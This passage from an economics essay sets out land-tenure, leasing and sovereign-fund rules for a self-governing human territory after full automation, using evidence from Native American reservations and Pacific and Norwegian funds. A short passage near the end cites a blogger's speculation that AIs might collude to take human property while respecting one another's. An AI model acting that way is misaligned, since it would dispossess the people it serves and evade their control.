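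## Setting the rules for owning and leasing land

Suppose the example territory covers a million hectares and earns $1 billion a year by leasing 100,000 of them to outside firms at $10,000 a hectare. Whether that income lasts depends on who may own the land and who may buy it. If residents can sell to anyone, they may accept high offers and sell off the territory one plot at a time. If nobody can sell, banks won't accept land as security for loans, and people invest less in their fields and buildings.

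### Why owners sell land that the group wants to keep

Suppose a village has 100 households, each with one field. A field is worth $200,000 to its owner, and an outside firm offers $300,000 for it. Each household also values living in a self-governing place at $500,000, and loses a hundredth of that value, or $5,000, for every field in the village that the firm acquires.

A household that sells its field gains $100,000 and loses self-government worth $5,000, for a net gain of $95,000. Each of its 99 neighbours also loses $5,000, or $495,000 in total. Selling brings the same net gain however many others have already sold, so all 100 households sell, and each ends up $400,000 worse off than if nobody had. A household that refuses while the other 99 sell does even worse, because it loses self-government worth $495,000 and gets no sale money.

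The villagers would choose differently if they voted on a joint sale. They would reject $300,000 a field but accept $800,000, which more than pays for everything they would lose. A ban on individual sales therefore protects the territory better against low offers than against very high ones. The grandchildren who would have inherited the land have no vote in the sale.

Native American reservations show how a territory's people can lose their land. After the US government began dividing reservations into family plots in 1887, Native Americans' land fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, according to *Checkerboards and Coase* (Akee 2009). Owners lost plots over unpaid taxes or sold them for less than they were worth. Land can also pass to outsiders without the border moving. Non-Indians own or control around 14 million acres inside reservations, according to *Political Economy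 of American Indian Self-Determination* (Cornell and Kalt 2010).

### What a ban on sales costs

A bank accepts land as security because it can sell the land if the borrower stops paying. Suppose a resident wants to borrow $200,000 to build a greenhouse that would earn $15,000 a year. The bank might charge 5 percent interest, or $10,000 a year, with land as security, but 12 percent, or $24,000 a year, without it. At the higher rate, the resident would not build the greenhouse.

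Reservations are a good place to measure this cost because plots with different kinds of title lie side by side. Some plots have full title, so their owners can sell or mortgage them. The rest are held in trust for individual families or the whole tribe.

*Land Tenure and Agricultural Productivity on Indian Reservations* (Anderson and Lueck, 1992) compared farming under the three kinds of land title on large reservations. *Testimony to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* (Anderson, 2016) reports that farm value per acre was 30 to 40 percent lower on individual trust land than on land with full title, and 85 to 90 percent lower on tribal trust land. But if officials and buyers chose the best plots for full title, those plots would have produced more under any kind of title.

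Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, dealt with this by comparing satellite images of plots within the same two-mile square, where the land is much alike. They also used the birth years of the first owners, because people born later received their plots later and fewer of them had full title when Congress froze the process in 1934. Individual trust plots had 4 percentage points less of their area under cultivation than full-title plots, and 0.2 points less under buildings. Little of this land has any crops or buildings, so the relative differences are larger. Full-title plots had 35 percent more land in cultivation and were 13 percent more likely to have buildings, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2023) summary of the research.

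Access to credit seems to be part of the reason. The gap widened where banks expanded near a reservation, as we would expect if only some owners could borrow from them. Owners with full title also combined neighbouring plots into larger farms more often. Dippel and colleagues estimated that full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

Long leases can recover much of this loss without a sale. In the late nineteenth century, the US government divided the land around Palm Springs, California, into one-mile squares and gave alternate squares to the Agua Caliente tribe and a railroad, so neither side got better land. Leases on the tribe's squares could last only five years until Congress raised the limit to 25 years in 1955 and to 99 years in 1959. At the 1960 census, the average home on trust land was worth 19 percent as much as one on full-title land. By 2004 the gap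 had fallen to about 8 percent, after Akee adjusted for which plots had left trust. The number of homes on trust land grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2000, compared with fourfold on the other squares.

The 1959 law also made it easier to take land out of trust and sell it. In 2004 only 51 percent of the homes on the tribe's original squares were still on trust land, so much of the building coincided with a loss of trust land. Still, homes that remained on trust land were worth about as much as similar homes elsewhere, which suggests that a long lease was enough for the people who built and bought them. Long leases may even have discouraged selling. A study described in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Long-Term Leasing Act of 1955* found that the longer leases allowed by the 1955 law significantly reduced the amount of land leaving individual trust.

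Akee and Jorgensen (2014), in *Property Institutions and Business Investments on American Indian Reservations*, found no difference in business investment between the two kinds of square and concluded that lack of collateral was not holding businesses back. This seems to conflict with the evidence on banks, but the two findings may be compatible. A hotel company with a 99-year lease brings its own money, so it hardly matters whether the landowner can borrow. Borrowing matters more to a family that wants to improve its own farm far from a resort town, because it has no such tenant to supply the money.

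### Land with too many owners

Some of the harm on reservations comes from inheritance rules that the territory could easily avoid. Heirs to individual trust land typically received equal shares of a plot they could not divide. If each owner leaves three heirs, a plot that starts with one owner has 81 after four generations. Rent of $8,100 a year then comes to $100 each, and a tenant may need the consent of owners who have never met each other.

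In *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty*, Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020) found that reservations with middling amounts of prime farmland had lower incomes from 1970 to 2010 than those with very little or a great deal. This is surprising because American counties with better farmland are richer. In an earlier draft, Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2017) combined an 1885 map of reservations with data on soil and rainfall to measure land quality before the government divided the land.

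Their explanation is that officials left the worst land with the tribes and granted full title to most of the best land, much of which went to settlers. Medium-quality land often ended up in individual trust, where the number of owners multiplied. After they adjusted for divided ownership, more prime land was associated with higher income. Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country* (2014) describes a study that also linked divided ownership to lower farm rents.

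The evidence on tribal land is harder to reconcile. Anderson and Lueck found it by far the least productive, yet Dippel and colleagues found that people used it more than individual trust land. Tribal land tends to be higher, steeper and poorer, which would lower its farm output under any form of ownership, and Dippel and colleagues did not claim to have isolated the effect of tribal ownership. Before the government divided the reservations, farming was growing quickly on many of them. The cultivated area per person grew by more than 10 percent a year on 18 of 33 reservations, according to research quoted in Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*. Fast growth is easier from a small base, but common ownership evidently did not prevent it.

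The worst choice for the territory is probably to have individuals jointly own a plot that they can neither sell nor decide by majority how to use. Shares in a land company would work better, because a shareholder with one vote in 81 cannot block a lease and can sell the share to another resident.

### Courts and self-government

Tenants and lenders also care who would hear a dispute. If a firm puts a $100,000 building on each hectare and expects a 2 percent chance each year that the territory will seize it, its expected loss is $2,000 per hectare a year. The firm would therefore offer $8,000 a hectare instead of $10,000, and lease income would fall to $800 million even if the territory never seized anything.

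Anderson and Parker (2008), in *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations*, argue that tribes have trouble making credible commitments to outside investors because a sovereign government can change the rules after they invest. They test this with a 1953 law that put about a third of the 81 largest reservations under state courts. Income per person grew about 30 percent more on those reservations than on the others.

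However, Congress mostly assigned the reservations state by state rather than at random, so the two groups were in different regional economies. Another problem, raised in a critique in the Native American news outlet ICT, is that most courts have held that the 1953 law does not let people sue tribes in state courts, although tribes are the biggest economic actors on most reservations. State courts may have helped private firms make contracts with one another, but they could hardly have reassured an investor who feared the tribal government.

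The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt emphasise self-rule instead. They call federal support for tribal self-government "the only strategy that has worked" after a century of failed policies. In their view, a tribe can prosper with few resources if its institutions are good, but will waste even rich resources if they are bad. Institutions also have to fit local ideas of legitimate authority. Their best-known comparison is between the White Mountain Apache in Arizona and the Oglala Sioux in South Dakota, who adopted similar constitutions with a strong central executive. The Apache were used to strong single leaders, but the Sioux had traditionally divided power, and their government was much less stable.

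Dippel (2014), in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, finds that reservations on which the US government combined several independent bands are 30 percent poorer today, even compared with other reservations of the same tribe. Officials may have combined bands where prospects were already worse, so Dippel also used old mining rushes, which led the government to concentrate bands for reasons unrelated to the bands themselves. People who chose to join a territory might get along better than bands the army put together, but the finding is still a reason to let separate communities control their own land.

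Median Native American household income ranges from roughly $20,000 to over $130,000 across 123 tribal nations. Marginal Revolution's *Why Some US Indian Reservations Prosper While Others Struggle* (2026) reports on an index by the economist Thomas Stratmann that scores the tribes' institutions from 0 to 13. Each extra point is associated with about $1,800 more household income, and casinos, resources and location do not explain most of the variation in income. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect richer tribes being able to afford better courts.

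Cornell and Kalt, like Anderson and Parker, want judges whom politicians cannot control, so the two views conflict less than they first appear to. Anderson and Parker (2017), in *Lessons in fiscal federalism from American Indian nations*, concluded that tribes should be free to choose their own mix of authorities. The territory could send lease disputes to an outside arbitrator and keep everything else in its own courts. That might recover the $200 million in the example above, but the territory would have to accept losing some cases.

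### Rules between free sale and a ban

A lease with an end date lets outsiders use land without owning it. If a tenant values money at an interest rate r, a prepaid lease of n years is worth this share of full ownership:

1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ

At a 5 percent discount rate, the first five years account for 22 percent of the present value of a constant, permanent income, the first 25 years for 70 percent and the first 99 years for 99 percent. A tenant with a new 99-year lease has almost the same reason to build as an owner. But fixing the rent for that long would be a mistake. If the rent started at $1 billion a year and market rents doubled every ten years, after 30 years the territory would still be collecting $1 billion a year for land that could rent for $8 billion. A rent review every five years, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements, would solve this.

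Data centres replace their computers every few years, so a 25-year lease may be long enough for them. Tenants let buildings decay as a lease nears its end unless the landlord agrees to buy them at a fair price. The landlord also has to be able to get the land back. Britain returned the New Territories of Hong Kong in 1997, when its 99-year lease ran out, but China was in a much stronger position than the territory would be.

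Restricting sales to members keeps ownership inside the community and gives local lenders some security, because they can resell a plot to another member. If members cannot lease to outsiders, the $1 billion in lease income disappears, and a hectare is worth only what a local farmer would pay. If they can, the income continues, and a hectare that rents for $10,000 a year should sell for around $200,000 at 5 percent interest. However, a few hundred rich families could gradually buy up the land and collect most of the billion. Outsiders could also pay a resident to buy on their behalf.

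Mexico's 1992 land reform began with a rule of this kind. Farmers could at first sell or lease their plots only within the community. Those who used the land productively later received full titles and could sell to anyone. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, the reform led to larger, more efficient farms and overall gains in welfare. But a territory that wanted to keep its land would have to retain the original limit on sales and leases.

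A right of first refusal lets the community match any outside offer. If outsiders bid for 1,000 of the leased hectares each year at $200,000 apiece, matching them costs $200 million, or a fifth of the lease income. The land bought for that sum earns $10 million a year, so matching is an investment if the community has the cash. If outsiders bid for 10,000 hectares at once, matching them would cost $2 billion, twice the year's lease income, and the protection fails. Sellers can also arrange a fake offer of $1 million for a hectare to get the community to match it. An independent valuation would limit this.

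Under collective leasing, the territory is the only landlord and shares the rent, which would give each resident $1,000 a year. This may be the only way to earn the full $1 billion. If most of the million hectares suited outside firms equally well, separate owners would undercut one another until rents were only a little above farm income. A hectare that grows five tonnes of grain brings in about $1,250 before costs. At a rent of $2,000 per hectare, the same 100,000 hectares would earn $200 million.

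A single landlord can also manage land badly. On the Fort Hall Reservation in Idaho, the federal agency that managed Native Americans' land rented some of it for as little as $50 an acre in the 1990s, while prime potato land nearby rented for $150 to $200, according to High Country News. If the territory's leasing office did equally badly, $1 billion in rent would shrink to between $250 million and $333 million. Public auctions and published contracts would make low rents harder to hide, and residents who each expected $1,000 a year would have a reason to check.

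A sensible design would use different rules for different land. Residents could own their homes and farms and sell them to one another, while outsiders could use land only under collective leases with an end date. The territory could lend to farmers from its own fund and resell their land to other residents if they defaulted. It would then not need foreign banks to accept that land as security.

### Hold-outs

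Separate ownership also causes difficulty when a tenant needs many adjoining plots. Suppose a firm would pay up to $10 million a year for 1,000 hectares but nothing for a site with gaps. The land belongs to 100 owners, who would each accept $20,000. Once 99 have signed for a total of $1.98 million, the last owner can demand up to $8.02 million. Every owner therefore wants to sign last, and the project may collapse even though everyone could have gained. With collective leasing, the owners could vote to accept the firm's offer and receive up to $100,000 each.

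*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, not a prediction, mentions land purchases of this sort. By 2036, its world consists of industrial zones full of robots, dense new towns, and preserves that cover 99 percent of the land. One of the reader's relatives has received a huge sum for land in an industrial zone. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the scenario, asks what happens to people who refuse such offers.

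The 99 percent figure also matters for the territory's income. If industry wanted only 1 percent of the territory, or 10,000 hectares, leasing it at $10,000 per hectare would bring in $100 million instead of $1 billion. An unusually good site might still attract more tenants.

Governments often force hold-outs to sell, which can go badly for the owners. In a special economic zone in Laos, Dialogue Earth met a retired official who had received notice that the state would confiscate her land. Sixteen years after the zone's creation, she had no specific offer of compensation, and she planned to stay unless she received land or money of equal value. If the territory lets a majority overrule an owner, it should pay the owner before they have to leave and exempt homes from forced sale where it can.

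The whole territory can hold out for a high price too. If a neighbour wants to run a power line across it and the route around would cost an extra $300 million a year, the territory can charge nearly that much for the crossing. If the territory asks for more, the neighbour will build around it or consider taking the land.

### Data centres on tribal land

American tribes are already deciding whether to lease land to the AI industry. Some have rejected large data centres, some welcome them and others have paused projects while they study the effects, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026). TechRadar's *Cherokee Nation joins list of tribes banning data centers on tribal lands* reports that the Cherokee Nation banned them on tribal lands in August over concerns about water, energy, noise and cultural sites.

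A study for the Northern Arapaho Tribe's business arm found that a small data centre could work on Wyoming's Wind River Reservation. The reservation had an advantage over other places because a tribe sets its own building codes and can issue permits faster. Residents remained opposed (Jackson 2026, *Tribal Data Center Study Had 'A Lot Of Options'*). This is some evidence that communities with collective control of land will turn down income from it. But tribes that refuse still receive federal funding, whereas the example territory could lose up to $500 million a year that it needs for imports.

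A ban also applies only within the territory that passes it. The Northern Cheyenne council in Montana voted unanimously in October to ban data centres, including projects already under way. The neighbouring Apsáalooke, or Crow, had taken no position by late that month, according to Ironcloud's *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* (2026). Developers are looking for sites both on and near tribal land. *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects* (News From The States, 2026) reports that officials in Page, Arizona, have approved a land sale agreement that prepares the way for a data centre.

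The Northern Cheyenne ban first came up in 2025 but stalled when the council lost office, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (2026). A new council revived it, and a later one could presumably repeal it. Selling land is harder to undo than repealing a ban, so the territory could let an ordinary majority approve a 25-year lease but require two votes, several years apart, for any permanent sale.

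## Building and protecting an investment fund

Exports and land leases pay for half of the example territory's imports, and the fund has to pay for the rest. In the long run the fund may matter more than exports, because investment income requires neither human labour nor customers who prefer human work. That income can also grow with the digital economy, while export production is limited by the hours people can work.

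Building the fund out of exports would take far too long. Suppose the territory saved a tenth of its export earnings, or $200 million in the first year, and invested it at 8 percent. If exports and import prices both rose by 5 percent a year, the territory would need about 98 years to build a fund that could pay for half of its imports. Most of the money therefore has to be in the fund when the territory is founded, and people can set aside less if they invest it well before then. For example, $25 billion invested at 15 percent ten years before the founding would grow to about $100 billion.

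Trammell and Patel argue that latecomers will struggle to catch up. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had underused workers whom imported machines made much more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and countries' relative incomes per person stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person. They advise anyone who wants a lasting share to buy early, invest in young private AI firms and take unusual risks, though they admit that most people who do this will go bust. A territory that relies on its investment income to buy essentials such as insulin can't safely take those risks.

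Some proposals would have governments acquire such stakes soon. *Lead, Own, Share* recommends that states buy into AI laboratories, computing and supply chains through sovereign wealth funds, which are government-owned investment funds. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth, with AI companies providing some of the initial money, according to Corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. Companies have a reason to contribute while they still need permission from human legislatures, so founders who wait until the companies need nothing from humans would have much less to bargain with.

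### How large the fund has to be

The fund must pay for $3 billion of imports in its first year and for the same quantity of imports every year after that. Call the first year's withdrawal W, the annual return r and the annual growth in import prices g. The withdrawals are then W, W(1 + g), W(1 + g)² and so on. A dollar due in n years requires only 1/(1 + r)ⁿ dollars today, because investment earnings supply the rest. Adding up what all the withdrawals require gives the size of the fund, F:

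F = W / (r − g)

This works only if the fund's return, r, is greater than the growth rate of import prices, g. With an 8 percent return and 5 percent growth in import prices, the example territory needs $100 billion, or $100,000 per resident, to cover imports that cost $3 billion in the first year ($3 billion divided by 0.03). The fund earns $8 billion that year, but residents can safely spend only $3 billion of it. The other $5 billion must stay in the fund, raising it to $105 billion, because the same imports will then cost $3.15 billion, which is again 3 percent of the fund.

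If import prices rise by 7 percent a year, the territory needs a fund of $300 billion. A $100 billion fund could then safely pay out only $1 billion a year, and would eventually run out if it paid for all the imports. If import prices rise by 8 percent or more a year, no fund is large enough.

The required fund size is just as sensitive to the return. Norway's fund averaged 6.6 percent a year from 1998 to 2025, according to the *Annual report 2025* of NBIM, the central bank unit that manages it. At that return and 5 percent price growth, the example territory would need about $188 billion. An economy of self-multiplying machines might pay investors much more, but if it also bid up the price of copper and fuel, the gap between the return and price growth might be no wider.

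The formula also holds only if income from exports and leases keeps up with import prices. If that income stayed at $3 billion a year while the $6 billion import bill rose by 5 percent a year, the fund would have to cover the whole $300 million increase in the second year, making that withdrawal 10 percent larger than the first. The territory would then need a fund of $162.5 billion instead of $100 billion.

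### Why ordinary inflation is the wrong measure

Consumer inflation tracks the prices of what an average household buys, which is very different from what the territory imports. Suppose energy and materials rise in price by 15 percent a year, digital and medical services rise by 5 percent, and manufactured goods fall by 5 percent. The example territory spends $2 billion on each of these three categories, so its import bill rises by 5 percent. An outside household that spends a tenth of its budget on energy and materials, and splits the rest equally between the other two, sees prices rise by only 1.5 percent. A designer who used that figure would plan a fund of $46 billion, less than half of what the territory needs.

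Even 5 percent would soon be too low. As energy and materials get more expensive, they make up more of the bill each year, and after five years the total bill would be rising faster than the fund's 8 percent return. If this continued, the territory could stay solvent only by using less energy or producing more of it at home.

Prices could diverge after full automation. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper if things go well, while inputs to the human economy, such as the human touch, become the bottleneck. The territory has plenty of human touch, so its bottleneck is more likely to be fuel and metals.

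Existing funds, too, sometimes use price measures that poorly match what their beneficiaries buy. The US Department of the Interior's *RMI Trust Fund Agreement*, which covers a fund for the Marshall Islands, refers to an index of the prices of everything the United States produces. That index includes services such as American legal work, whose prices matter less to the islanders than those of imported rice and diesel.

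The fund can reduce this risk by owning companies that sell what the territory buys. If doubled energy and material prices raised the profits on its energy and mining shares by $2 billion a year, the gain would cancel the increase in the import bill. Such shares can rise while others fall. Norway's fund lost 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but energy companies rose the most of any sector while utilities and property fell, according to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026).

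### How existing funds have done

| Fund | Source of money | Withdrawal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil and gas revenue | About 3 percent of its value a year, averaged over time |
| Alaska | Oil and mineral royalties | Up to 5 percent a year of its average value over five years |
| Kiribati | Colonial revenue, later fishing fees | Earnings above a floor that rises 2 percent a year |
| Micronesia, Marshall Islands and Palau | Mostly US contributions | Payments limited by agreements with the United States |

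Norway's fund has the best record. By September 2025 the government had put in 6,107 billion kroner and taken out 687 billion, while investment returns had added 12,826 billion, according to NBIM's *Key figures 3Q 2025*. According to The Star's *Norway’s US$1.8 trillion NBIM trails benchmark* (2024), the fund mostly follows stock and bond indexes under a strict mandate from the finance ministry, so its success did not require exceptional stock picking. It earned 4.3 percent a year after inflation and costs.

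Norway can also tolerate large swings in value, because most Norwegians work and pay tax. Its fund was 72 percent invested in shares in mid-2026. The fund lost 1.9 percent in the first quarter of that year but gained 9.4 percent over the half-year, its largest half-year gain on record in kroner, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026). A territory that depends on its fund for half its imports would find a long slump much harder to endure.

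Alaska's fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, which shows that $100,000 per resident is achievable. The state pays some of the earnings to residents in cash, whereas Norway spends its fund's money on public services. Alaska's constitution protects the principal but not the payments. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the payments, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto.

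Kiribati's fund began in 1956 with A$556,000. It grew to over A$600 million by 2000, but the government then made large withdrawals because revenue was weak and spending was rising. By 2012 the fund's value per person had fallen by about half after inflation, to A$3,700, despite a 1996 policy of keeping at least A$4,700 per person. This history comes from the *RERF Annual Report 2024* (2025) of Kiribati's Ministry of Finance & Economic Development.

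The government then replaced its fund managers, switched to tracking indexes and stopped making withdrawals for several years. The fund reached A$1 billion in 2019, and in 2020 the cabinet promised to keep that amount, adjusted for inflation, as a minimum. In 2023 it weakened the promise, and the minimum now rises by 2 percent a year whatever the inflation rate. If prices rose by 5 percent a year, the minimum would lose a quarter of its buying power in ten years.

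The IMF (2026) projects that Kiribati's fund will grow from A$1,600 million in 2024 to A$1,853 million in 2028, but that its value per person in 2006 prices will fall from A$7,784 to A$7,651. The IMF also criticises basing withdrawals on each year's returns, because this makes public revenue more volatile. It has recommended limiting withdrawals to between 3 and 5 percent of the fund's balance, according to IntelliNews' *Kiribati must slash spending to fund climate defences, IMF warns*.

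The payout rule would make a large difference to the example territory in a bad year. If its $100 billion fund fell by 20 percent, a rule that paid out only the year's earnings would provide nothing, and imports would have to fall by half. A rule that paid 3 percent of the balance would provide $2.4 billion. A rule that paid 3 percent of a five-year average balance, using averaging as Alaska does, would provide $2.88 billion if the fund had been worth $100 billion in each of the previous four years. But if the fund didn't recover, the averaging rule would pay out too much for several years.

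The United States set up funds for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands under its Compacts of Free Association, which give it exclusive military access to the islands. Starting in 2004, it reduced its grants each year and put growing amounts into the funds, which were supposed to provide income once the grants ended in 2023. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, warned in *Compacts of Free Association* (2007) that this income might not last.

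GAO's later report *Compacts of Free Association* estimated a 36 percent chance that Micronesia's fund would pay nothing in at least one year before 2034, and a 12 percent chance for the Marshall Islands' fund. This could happen even if the funds held plenty of money, because their rules protected the principal. Shortages can therefore result from overly strict limits on spending the principal as well as from loose ones.

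The United States ended up extending its support for another 20 years. By November 2025, Micronesia's fund held $1.98 billion and the Marshall Islands' held $1.6 billion, according to GAO's *Compacts of Free Association* (2026). Based on the latest censuses, that is about $26,000 and $38,000 per resident, far below the $100,000 the example territory needs. Congress did not pass the law needed for the extension until March 2024, so the islands received that fiscal year's money only as the year was ending and could not spend all of it.

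### How Nauru lost its fund

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, once had a fund large enough to support its people indefinitely. Phosphate rock, the country's only export, made it one of the richest in the world per person. The Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust was worth about A$1.3 billion at its peak around 1991, or A$130,000 for each of roughly 10,000 people. At the 4.3 percent Norway has earned after inflation, the trust could have paid out A$56 million a year, or A$5,600 per person, without shrinking.

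When phosphate prices started to fall in about 1988, Nauru's government did not cut its spending to match its falling income. Nauruans paid no income tax, and the state ran an airline with far more seats than the island could fill. The government drew on the trust's reserves and borrowed heavily.

The government also lost money through bad investments and corruption (RNZ 2025). In June 1993, more than 100 Nauruan dignitaries flew to London for the opening night of *Leonardo the Musical*, which the government had financed. It closed within a month and lost millions of dollars. According to a history by the law firm Allens, the government suspected that money was missing from some of the trust's deals. A partner in the firm's London office had worked on the first big deal in December 1991.

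By 2002 only about A$138 million was left in Nauru's fund, according to one widely quoted estimate. In 2004 receivers moved to recover about A$240 million that Nauru owed to the American lender GE Capital. Time's *Can Nauru Stay Afloat?* describes Nauru's president staying at the time in Nauru House, a Melbourne skyscraper the country had bought when it was richer. Nauru had to sell the building. In 2001 it had begun housing asylum seekers for Australia in return for aid, and it came to depend heavily on that arrangement.

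Nauru's politicians could both spend the fund's capital and run up debts that put its assets at risk. The territory's constitution could ban both and require the government to publish audited accounts. Kiribati's fund fell below the minimum set by cabinet policy, which shows that such a policy is too weak. However, a constitutional ban could stop the territory from using its own money in an emergency. Allowing emergency withdrawals only with a large majority would be a reasonable compromise.

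### Whether large investors would earn more

Trammell and Patel expect large private investors to keep earning higher returns than small ones, because research and advice cost them less per dollar invested. They cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's biggest university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size.

Many of the fastest-growing companies are also private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen to 19 percent, from 8 percent in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because more of a company's value now lies in secret technology that small investors can't assess. If a few people end up with nearly all the wealth, companies will also have little reason to go public to raise money from everyone else.

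A slightly lower return would require a much larger fund. If import prices rose by 5 percent a year, a fund that earned 7 percent instead of 8 would need $150 billion instead of $100 billion to keep paying for the same imports. This is an argument for pooling residents' money, because someone with $100,000 has little chance of buying into a private AI company, while a $100 billion fund can hire analysts and negotiate directly. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) makes a similar case for collective funds. Even so, $100 billion might not count as large for long, and Norway's fund is already about twenty times that size.

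Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap by making private companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool. Small investors also own parts of some private companies indirectly, through shares in public companies such as Microsoft.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes the broader claim that capital will eventually receive almost all income. He points out that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, new machines must earn 33 percent a year, and keep earning that forever for capital to grow without limit. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't answer the claim about large and small investors.

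Other critics think Trammell and Patel are too optimistic about human investors of any size. A commenter on their essay argued that rapid change would create new kinds of capital faster than index funds could add them, and that AIs would know about them first. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, argues that if AIs are allowed to own property, they will end up with nearly all of it because they will be the best investors. In that case even Norway would be a small investor, and following an index would be less safe than its record suggests.

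### A smaller share of a larger economy

The territory could own a falling share of world wealth without its residents becoming poorer, as Hanson expected of humans in general. Suppose everyone outside also earns 8 percent but reinvests all of it. The territory spends 3 percent of its fund each year, so the fund grows by only 5 percent. After 50 years, the fund is 11 times its original size and outside wealth is 47 times its original size. The territory's relative share has fallen by three-quarters, but it can still buy the same imports. It would have to spend nothing from the fund to keep its share constant.

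Thezvi would gladly accept a thousandfold increase in personal wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Many people care more about how their wealth compares with others'. But a designer mainly needs to know whether growing wealth outside the territory makes imports harder to afford. If richer outsiders bid up the price of energy by 8 percent a year, the fund can't keep up with its energy bill, and the territory's standard of living falls along with its share of total wealth.

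A falling share also threatens sovereignty in practice, because rich outsiders can buy political influence. Thezvi accepts this objection to inequality. An outsider who could easily pay every resident $1 million to vote for a land sale might get the land without breaking any law.

### How much control ownership provides

Trammell and Ho rank ways to support people after full automation by how much control they give people over the machines. The weakest relies on gifts from the owners of robots, who keep giving because each expects the others to punish anyone who stops. Under a basic income, a government taxes companies and pays citizens, who can influence the companies only by voting in elections. A sovereign wealth fund gives the public more control, because the state votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever a company moves. Giving citizens their own shares lets them do this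 without the government as an intermediary. The strongest arrangement also gives them devices to direct, shut down or destroy particular machines.

Trammell and Ho point out that developed countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly, so promised payments might last. But these people, like Moravec's pensioners, vote in the countries that pay them. Gifts and basic income from outside would be less secure for the territory's residents, who would not have that vote.

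If the territory spread its fund across many companies, it would have little influence over any of them. A $100 billion fund spread across outside companies worth $1,000 trillion would hold one vote in 10,000. The territory could instead put $10 billion into a medicine company worth $30 billion and have a third of the votes, but it would lose heavily if the company failed.

Controlling equipment directly is also expensive. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, so $10 billion of chips would be worth $1.7 billion after five years. Trammell and Ho say that devices for destroying the equipment would carry immense risks if badly implemented. A neighbour might also seize the machines before anyone could use the devices.

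Dividing the fund into individual accounts would make it harder for a government to waste the money as Nauru's did. But residents could then sell their shares or take them when they left, and small accounts would lose the advantages of pooling.

### Who could freeze the money

Investors seldom hold legal title to their shares. BlackRock and Northern Trust manage Kiribati's investments, and another American bank, BNY Mellon, holds them as custodian. The registered owner of most shares listed in the United States is Cede & Co., which acts for a central depository. The investor has a claim on a bank or broker, which in turn has a claim on the depository. American courts would normally decide any dispute.

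Micronesia's fund is a non-profit corporation under District of Columbia law, according to Alpha Maven's *Trust Fund for the People of the Federated States of Micronesia*. The FSM government's *2023 Amended Compact Trust Fund Agreement (CTFA)* limits the fund's investments to securities on US exchanges and others that a joint committee approves. Micronesia benefits from the money but can't freely move it out of American reach.

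Private creditors can get far more of a country's money frozen than it owes them. In 2017, BNY Mellon froze about $22 billion of Kazakhstan's national fund because two investors were trying to collect an arbitration award of roughly $500 million through European courts. The following year, a Belgian court reduced the freeze to about the size of the claim. If the example territory's whole fund were frozen, the territory would have to find another $3 billion for imports during the litigation.

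The fund's safety also depends on whether other countries recognise the territory and its government. British courts kept Nicolás Maduro's government from withdrawing nearly $2 billion of Venezuelan gold from the Bank of England because Britain had recognised his rival as president. Many countries' laws protect the property of foreign states from private creditors, but a territory that nobody recognised as a state might not get this protection.

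Governments can also freeze assets for political reasons. The United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves after the Taliban took power in 2021. The next year, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze around $300 billion of Russia's reserves.

Hanson argues that machines would uphold property law because they rely on it themselves. Abolishing all human shareholdings might frighten other investors, but this reliance offers little protection against freezing one owner's account, which would leave everyone else's working normally. Thezvi goes further and suggests that AIs might jointly take human property while respecting one another's.

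Spreading the fund among custodians in different jurisdictions helps if those jurisdictions act independently. With $25 billion in each of four places, a freeze in one would cost the example territory $750 million a year, or an eighth of its imports. But the freeze on Russia's reserves showed that governments can act together, and the digital economy might have only one legal system.

The territory could also keep two years' withdrawals, or $6 billion, at home as gold and stockpiles of essential imports. At an 8 percent return, it would give up $480 million a year in earnings. The stockpiles would be more reliable than the gold, which is useful in a freeze only if somebody outside is still willing to sell goods to the territory.

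## Choosing taxes, a currency and rules on capital

The fund can pay for imports, but the example territory also has to pay teachers, judges and nurses, and most governments do that with taxes. Moravec warned that heavy taxes would drive robot companies away. He expected the companies to operate globally while small self-governing communities, which he called "tribes", taxed them locally, so tribes would learn to ask for less. He also thought that poorer countries could attract robot industry with sites, raw materials and lower taxes, because the industry would no longer need trained workers. This competition could help the territory as well as hurt it, but the territory would gain only if it kept its taxes low.

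### How fast capital could leave

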